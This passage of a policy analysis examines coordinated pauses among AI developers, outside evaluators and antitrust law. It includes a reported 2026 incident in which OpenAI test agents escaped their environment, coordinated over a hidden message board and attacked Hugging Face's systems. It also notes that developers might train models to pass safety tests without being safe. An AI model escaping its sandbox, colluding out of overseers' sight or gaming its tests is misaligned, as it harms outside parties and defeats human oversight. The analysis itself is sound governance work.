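The damage depends on the step at which a developer stops cooperating. If it never tests its model, nobody learns of any danger that should be reported. An employee could reveal that the developer skipped testing, or an auditor with the right to inspect documents could discover it. If the developer tests the model but hides a failure, its rivals continue without knowing about it. A mutual auditor prevents such concealment by running the tests itself.

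If a rival ignores the notice, the model that failed is still on hold, so the pause has removed one source of danger. But the rival's model may soon have the same ability. Alaga and Schuett concede that if pausing is voluntary, one developer that doesn't take part might be enough to cause severe harm.

A developer that refuses to strengthen its safeguards during the investigation leaves its own models exposed to whatever the others are fixing. The joint response could also break down over when to resume, because the developers whose models have not failed a test will probably want to restart before the one whose model did. If one of them restarts early, the rest must either follow or fall behind.

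Contracts can make ignoring a notice more expensive, but courts in many countries rarely force a company to keep a promise if it can pay damages instead. Alaga and Schuett suggest that penalties could be tied to revenue and that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause. A cutoff could stop a developer that rents its computers, but some developers, such as Google, own their data centres.

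### False alarms and other objections

One failed test can stop every participant, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each safe model has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one needless joint pause that year is 1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 38%. If the auditor independently repeated every failed test before notifying anyone, the chance would fall to about 1%. But if one test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, two tests would both catch it only 81% of the time.

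Real tests are harder to interpret than this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are very hard to make informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). So a developer facing an expensive pause would have good grounds to challenge the result.

Alaga and Schuett also answered the objection that a pause would help China. They argued in 2023 that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully, that American chip controls would slow those companies, and that fear of the Communist Party gave them less reason to build frontier language models. The last reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies build models only months behind the frontier. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not for one of half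 a year.

The leading developer could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett argue that transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this risky, because several teams would probably have to take part in the deception. It seems more likely that a developer would cheat to avoid a pause, by training its model to pass the tests without making it safe or by deploying a different version from the one the auditor saw. Alaga and Schuett propose secret test questions and technical checks that the deployed version matches the audited one, but they expect that auditors will still need to monitor models after release.

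Capabilities could also jump suddenly after a pause if developers spent it finding better training methods on small models, then applied them all at once when large-scale training resumed. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow both releases and capabilities research. This is difficult because some safety techniques also make models more capable, so they suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

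They accept that no empirical evidence yet shows that the scheme would work, but they cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but people can agree with it while having very different thresholds for what is "sufficiently" dangerous.

They warned that a test designed to draw out dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous, especially if an irresponsible organisation runs it. The attack on Hugging Face later began in such a test.

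### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which covers Hugging Face's disclosure.

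| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, repaired it and let testing resume | OpenAI's responders and, from 6 July, the maker of the affected software |
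| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as its customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company yet knew of OpenAI's role |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI and, from 20 July, Hugging Face |
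| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public, including its rivals |

OpenAI made the connection almost eight weeks after the first sighting. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The attack came two weeks after the decision not to stop the test. The procedure failed at detection and internal decision-making, before the question of warning anyone outside OpenAI came up.

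The responders on 27 June had noticed that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand what communication between the agents meant. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

On 27 June the test continued because OpenAI staff saw no need to stop it. Under a new rule, the company expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

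OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, so a different kind of misbehaviour might still go unnoticed. The new rules also deal mainly with what happens inside OpenAI. They assign decisions such as notifying affected parties, but the technical report does not list warning rival developers or a government among those decisions.

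### Who told whom

In its account of its response, OpenAI describes contacts with Hugging Face, the software maker and other services that its agents had used, but mentions no private warning to rival developers. OpenAI may have sent one, since the Forum keeps members' warnings confidential. But Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that, three days after the announcement, AI executives were publicly demanding details of how the attack had happened. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, and did so on 26 August.

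An earlier warning might have been useful, because Anthropic has since disclosed that its own models also got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, they could have checked their own tests. The Forum's brief, published two weeks before, recommends voluntarily sharing this kind of early signal.

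It is less clear when the US government found out. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. The same day, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Courtney Rozen of Reuters. The official's statement does not specify who briefed Kratsios or whether the briefing came before OpenAI's announcement.

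OpenAI did have a channel to the government through its testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But these agreements cover testing before release, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

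The law had a similar gap. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found no public reporting standard in the federal framework, no formal process in the industry, and state laws that did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that its rules may not cover an internal prototype. A law that required reporting based on what a model did, whether or not it was on sale, would close this gap.

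OpenAI decided on its own to stop the test, shut down the model and later pause some training. No joint decision followed. Other developers could read about the incident, but no procedure required them to meet, examine their own models or explain why they were continuing.

Coordinated pausing might not have changed this, because a pause is triggered when a model fails a test of its capabilities. At OpenAI, the danger came from what the agents did during a test, regardless of their score. To cover such cases, a scheme would also need to trigger a pause when an agent escapes its test environment.

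### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR to investigate with Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI knew about the signs in May, so the public has only the company's account of that part of the timeline.

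OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it was also under pressure because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

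A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents. METR itself has called for independent root cause investigations in which investigators could search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

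### Embedded evaluators as a reporting channel

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September would already be on site when the first signs of an attack appeared, whereas investigators who arrive afterward can only explain what happened. An evaluator outside the company's chain of command might have asked in June why the test was still running.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both appointed outside auditors by December 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic then gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research,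 Transluce and Goodfire. The White House accord requires an outside auditor, but its other signatories could choose one who visits occasionally and sees much less.

Evaluators can report only what they can see. At Anthropic, METR has tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. OpenAI gives each evaluating organisation what it needs for a particular assessment, which may include unreleased models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but not this narrower access. Evaluators whose access was chosen for one question may never come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

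Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators will find fewer problems if staff tell them less.

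METR and Apollo have fairly strong rights to publish their findings. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's assessments and can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those at the lowest of its three levels need permission to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, and the company cannot demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

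Even if an evaluator has the right to publish, neither company's terms, as reported, require it to alert rivals or a government as soon as it finds something dangerous. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks after the June alert. An evaluator limited to publishing a report could have described the danger accurately but far too late.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but as METR's experience shows, even an unpaid evaluator has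 a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can withdraw its access. Each company would have less influence over its evaluators if every developer had to contribute to a common fund and an independent board paid the evaluators from it.

Even a well-funded evaluator with complete access cannot order a developer to stop. If it had objected on 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have listened and still let the test continue. The evaluator could then have gone to senior executives or the board and, where its contract allowed, to the public. These steps could have put real pressure on OpenAI, but the company would still have made the decision.

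METR is nevertheless close to being the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett imagined. In 2023 they thought that only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, could do the job. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To act as a mutual auditor, it would need permission to tell each company about a dangerous finding at the other, and a promise from both to pause after such a warning. The companies could grant the permission first, since a warning would help whichever of them received it. The promise would be much harder to obtain, because each company would have to stop its own work over a failure at its rival.

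## Antitrust law as an obstacle to agreement

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to pause whenever METR found a dangerous ability in either company's models. A customer, a competitor or a government lawyer could ask a court to forbid the arrangement. The companies' consent would not protect it, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making certain agreements.

A court that found the pact illegal could order the companies to end it and pay damages. Even if no one brought an antitrust suit, a developer that resumed training early might never have to pay the agreed penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract if doing so would bring about what the antitrust laws forbid. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that developers may be deterred from working together on safety by the prospect of an antitrust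 case, even one they would win.

### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so the Supreme Court has long held that it covers only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1, even if its customers lose as much as they would under an agreement.

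Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Some kinds of agreement are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them outright, or "per se". These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. In a per se case, the plaintiff must prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot justify it by its good effects. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two standards decisive for pacing agreements.

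The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust suits, and the Department can also bring criminal charges. A promise by one of them not to sue does not bind the others.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose several AI companies with 40 million subscribers agree to a six-month slowdown, and a court finds that it made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The subscribers have lost $480 million, so the companies would owe $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one company, which could not make the others pay a share. A developer with a small part in a pact would therefore risk much more than its own share of the damage.

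### Why a pause may count as a restriction of output

In a typical cartel, producers agree to make less so that they can charge more. Developers that paused together would also supply less than they could have, or supply it later. Felstead thinks a court could treat an agreement to pause, delay releases or cap capabilities as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight make the same point about pacing, and add that wording matters because a promise to slow down collectively looks much worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

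Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheaply built, dangerous buildings. The Court replied that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable, and that only Congress could make an exception to the law on those grounds. In 1990 it condemned outright a boycott by Washington lawyers who defended poor people and wanted higher fees, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

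Developers defending a pacing agreement would argue, much as the engineers did, that unrestrained competition endangers the public. Two differences might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason. The engineers had banned price competition, which a pacing agreement need not touch, and a frontier model could itself cause the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent. But the 1978 decision also limits which benefits count under that rule, so the developers would have to show a benefit to competition as well as to safety.

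Felstead identifies two reasons a court might not condemn a safety pause among AI developers outright. Courts sometimes hold back when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and such a pause would be new. They also hold back when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams have to agree on rules before they can play each other, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers would have difficulty making this second argument, because they are all selling advanced AI now without a joint pause.

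### Five ways to arrange a pause

Felstead, a lawyer, applies antitrust law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. He also raises the possibility of using a standard-setting body.

| Arrangement | Do rivals agree with one another? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses by its own decision | No | Low |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
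| Each developer signs a contract with a mutual auditor | Possibly, through linked contracts | Substantial, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| A standard-setting body writes the safety tests | Yes, on the tests | Lower, because the rule of reason applies to the body's work on standards |
| A law requires the pause | No | None from obeying the law |

Of the five options, a pause required by law carries the least antitrust risk, because the developers are obeying the government and have made no agreement with one another. It is also the only option that binds a developer that refuses to join.

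A unilateral pause is almost as safe, but it gives a developer no assurance that its rivals will pause too. A developer may also watch its rivals and match what they do, since courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. Public conditional offers are riskier. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The FTC used a separate law from the ban on anticompetitive agreements, one that also covers invitations to collude that nobody accepts, and Valassis settled. Amodei and Hassabis were much less specific when they said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. More precise conditional commitments would be more useful, but they would also look more like offers.

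The mutual auditor is harder to classify. Felstead is less optimistic than Alaga and Schuett that it would reduce the antitrust risk, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. That may function as a coordinated restriction even if each company signed only with the auditor. He thinks an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. The developers could avoid most of the risk if each promised to pause only when its own model failed, but a rival with a similar model could then carry on.

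In 2004, Congress gave standard-setting bodies some antitrust protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to their standards work. To qualify, a body must have open and balanced procedures, offer a right of appeal, and decide by consensus, which here means general agreement rather than unanimity. A body run only by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might fail this test. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. Felstead leaves open whether a mutual auditor could qualify.

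He also shows that OpenAI might have broken the law by keeping its old promise to assist a rival close to building AGI. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own. But assisting the rival would have required the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have had an agreement under which OpenAI left the market.

### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety, which they had been doing for several weeks. Amodei and Lehane may have been discussing different things, since the law treats a conversation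 about safety tests very differently from an agreement to slow down.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view the regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. He did not name Anthropic, and he said that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy.

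Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a blunter version from Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competitors. By 7 October, the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, presented this as the administration's position. Koenig reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This request goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay, which makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

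Other officials were more welcoming but saw no need for an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe. These statements do not establish that a joint slowdown would be lawful.

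Some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in mid-September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies doubted the idea, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with the companies that asked for the exemption, which gives him a commercial interest, but it is also the kind of competitor that antitrust law protects.

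### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, before the government had reached a decision, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they claim that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an order against the agreement and a jury trial. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country and say that these people's subscriptions will be worth less (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

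The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. The plaintiffs argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

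The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver and the events that followed prove the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need a waiver, and none existed. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day after that, Lehane confirmed that the companies were already working together. This is the most awkward part of the case for the companies, but knowing that an agreement might be illegal does not prove that there was one. If courts accepted the inference too readily, a company would be safer keeping quiet about its legal doubts than asking the government to resolve them.

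The claim of an agreement has several weaknesses. The executives who replied to Amodei endorsed different things. Only Altman made a commitment, and like Anthropic's, it was to admit evaluators, not to slow down. Google kept releasing models quickly. OpenAI did pause some training, but the pause began before Amodei's essay appeared, and OpenAI attributed it to its own security incidents. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers lost something, which means comparing today's models with the ones the companies would otherwise have released.

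Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. American courts protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition. Much of what the executives wrote in September was lobbying of this kind. The weeks of private talks are a greater legal risk to the companies. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and may learn from them whether the talks covered pace as well as safety.

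None of the four companies immediately responded to CBS News' request for comment. Altman's and Lehane's statements suggest one defence, that the companies were working together on safety and needed no permission to do so. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October, in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, that SpaceXAI had tried in court to separate itself from the other defendants and had invoked arbitration. In arbitration, a private arbitrator would decide customers' claims, usually one at a time. SpaceXAI has reason to want its own case because the public evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI.

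*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) reports that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The case was still a proposed class action, so no judge had yet allowed the four subscribers to sue on behalf of the other subscribers. Unless the court then moved unusually fast, it had not decided by the start of December whether the companies had made an agreement, or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

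The same companies also face the opposite demand. On 12 November, non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the non-profits won, the companies would pause under a court order, which is much safer under antitrust law than a pact. A private settlement in which the five companies agreed to pause would be riskier, because it would be an agreement between competitors.

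### Asking the enforcers first

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they act. They describe their plan, and the Department generally replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to say, or that it will sue. Felstead suspects that developers have held back from asking for fear that the Department would decline to say, which would leave them uncertain after they had drawn attention to themselves. Woodward's offer of a meeting should reduce that fear. But a favourable letter describes only the Department's present intentions, so the Department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless.

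The Justice Department's business review procedure has worked quickly in an emergency. In July 2020 the Department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. However, that plan was meant to increase supply, whereas AI developers that paused would be reducing the supply of their own products.

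General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it.

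Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers, and different thresholds would not solve the problem for a pacing agreement. A limit on the frontier works only if nearly every developer there joins, but the guidelines offered protection only if enough competitors stayed out. A more complete pacing agreement therefore reduces the risk more but also looks worse to an antitrust enforcer.

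The Justice Department is considering new guidance for AI, according to Mondaq. U.S. antitrust agencies could model such guidance on their 2014 cybersecurity statement, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement would suit the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange, but Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

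### Protection under existing statutes

Unlike guidance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 binds courts, which must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a joint research venture. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages. In the example of the 40 million subscribers, the companies would owe $480 million instead of $1.44 billion. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests and benchmarks.

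The Act may not cover a pause, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products and agreements that divide a market. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and follow a transparent process that others can review. This would be a modest change to the text, but Congress would have to pass it.

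The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. A company that keeps to an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust suits, including those brought by private plaintiffs, against whom a business review letter gives no defence. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

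A pacing agreement might qualify for antitrust protection under Section 708 if the government accepted that AI agents threaten critical infrastructure. But the president would have to approve the agreement, and Trump has dismissed the danger as a hoax. Even with his approval, a developer could still refuse to join.

### A new safe harbour

Congress could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust claims. It did so for cybersecurity in 2015, when it allowed companies to exchange information about threats and help one another counter them. Felstead supports a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would protect companies exchanging "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The Institute also proposes letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the safe harbour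 would otherwise protect.

Developers could rely on this law for warnings, joint tests and help during an incident. It is doubtful that the law would protect a joint slowdown, because a company that stops training is not obviously giving anyone information or assistance. A safe harbour for slowdowns would have to mention pauses or limits explicitly, and would probably meet much more opposition than one for sharing information.

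American permission would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers, by contrast, would be holding back to reduce a danger to the public. The treaty allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. A pact among all frontier developers might fail the last condition. Felstead suggests examining the EU's general exemptions for cooperation between competitors, but the exemption for joint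 research excludes most limits on output. Developers could follow a pause required by EU law without breaching Article 101.

### Whether developers need an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether such an agreement needs an exemption or guidance. It printed their answers without names. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their reasons matter more than how many held each view.

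Some thought existing law was enough. One contributor conceded that fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation, but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" when a standard-setting organisation might work instead. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had already shown they lack the incentive to make it safe. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers can do more under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

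The distrust of exemptions has a historical basis. One of the Chamber's contributors warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In a well-known case that went before the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code, which the members of a private association voted on. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting, and the plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Antitrust law gave the plastic conduit's manufacturer a remedy, which a broad exemption for safety standards could have taken away. A small AI developer might need the same remedy if its larger competitors wrote a test that only they could pass.

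The best argument for an exemption comes from a contributor who opposed one. The contributor objected to letting agencies or courts weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the comparison is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. Accepting safety as an excuse could also invite others, such as protecting jobs or the environment. The contributor therefore preferred guidance, which is easier to change than a law if new technology makes it outdated. But if the engineers' case does forbid weighing safety against competition, guidance cannot permit it. Even if the agencies promised not to sue over a pacing agreement, a subscriber could still sue and win.

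The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for sharing warnings and designing tests, which are probably already lawful, so developers mainly need reassurance. To agree to slow down, developers would need protection that also binds courts and private plaintiffs. One contributor accepted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope if there were neither.

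If Congress were willing to legislate, it could also order the slowdown itself. That would remove the antitrust problem and bind a developer such as Meta, whereas an exemption would only let the willing developers agree. But under an exemption, developers could adjust a limit faster than Congress could amend a law, and legislators who are unsure about a compulsory slowdown might at least allow a voluntary one. Congress could reduce the danger of a cartel by making the exemption expire after a few years, requiring the companies to publish their agreements, and excluding any discussion of prices or customers.

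## Acting without the party that refuses

Developers that cannot persuade a rival, or cannot lawfully make a deal with one, can still act. The mildest option is unilateral restraint, in which each willing developer limits only itself and the holdout remains unrestricted. A small coalition also leaves the holdout unrestricted but gives it a reason to join later. Purchasing rules, lawsuits and trade bans can make refusal expensive, and a law can prohibit it. An agreement between states could extend such a law to developers that no single government can reach.

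### Restraint by one company

A developer can stop its own work without anyone's consent and with little antitrust risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work in 2026. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| Company | What it held back | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
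| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September |
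| Anthropic | A major training run | At least six weeks from November |
| Meta | The release of its Muse agent | Several months |

OpenAI gave details of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The New Indian Express reported in *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* that OpenAI cancelled the Astra release because the model did not meet safety standards in internal tests.

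Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of the product, but the company can keep training a successor. Stopping training and tests also prevents accidents during that work, like the attack on Hugging Face. So although Meta's delay was longer than OpenAI's August pause, it did less to slow the frontier.

There is little sign that one company's pause slowed another. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work that summer, but each was dealing with its own security incidents. Google kept up its rapid releases that autumn. However, developers don't publish weekly figures on their computing use, so a rival could have slowed down or sped up without outsiders noticing.

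Mark Zuckerberg sees Meta's delay as proof that a company can act alone. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also wants developers to commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. One company could do this without the others, but the amount of computing power it uses for research could grow even as the share shrinks. A developer that cut research from 50% to 30% of its computing power while doubling the total would have 20% more for research than before.

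Restraint by one company cannot entrench that company, because it helps competitors that are behind. Critics can more plausibly object that restraint drives customers, researchers and their work to competitors. This is a real drawback of a long pause in training, but it matters less for dangerous experiments on a company's own models. For example, when Anthropic halted outside hacking tests, those tests did not move to Google.

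### A coalition that stays open

Two or more willing developers can set up a joint arrangement and let others join later. This works only if the members benefit even while the holdout stays outside.

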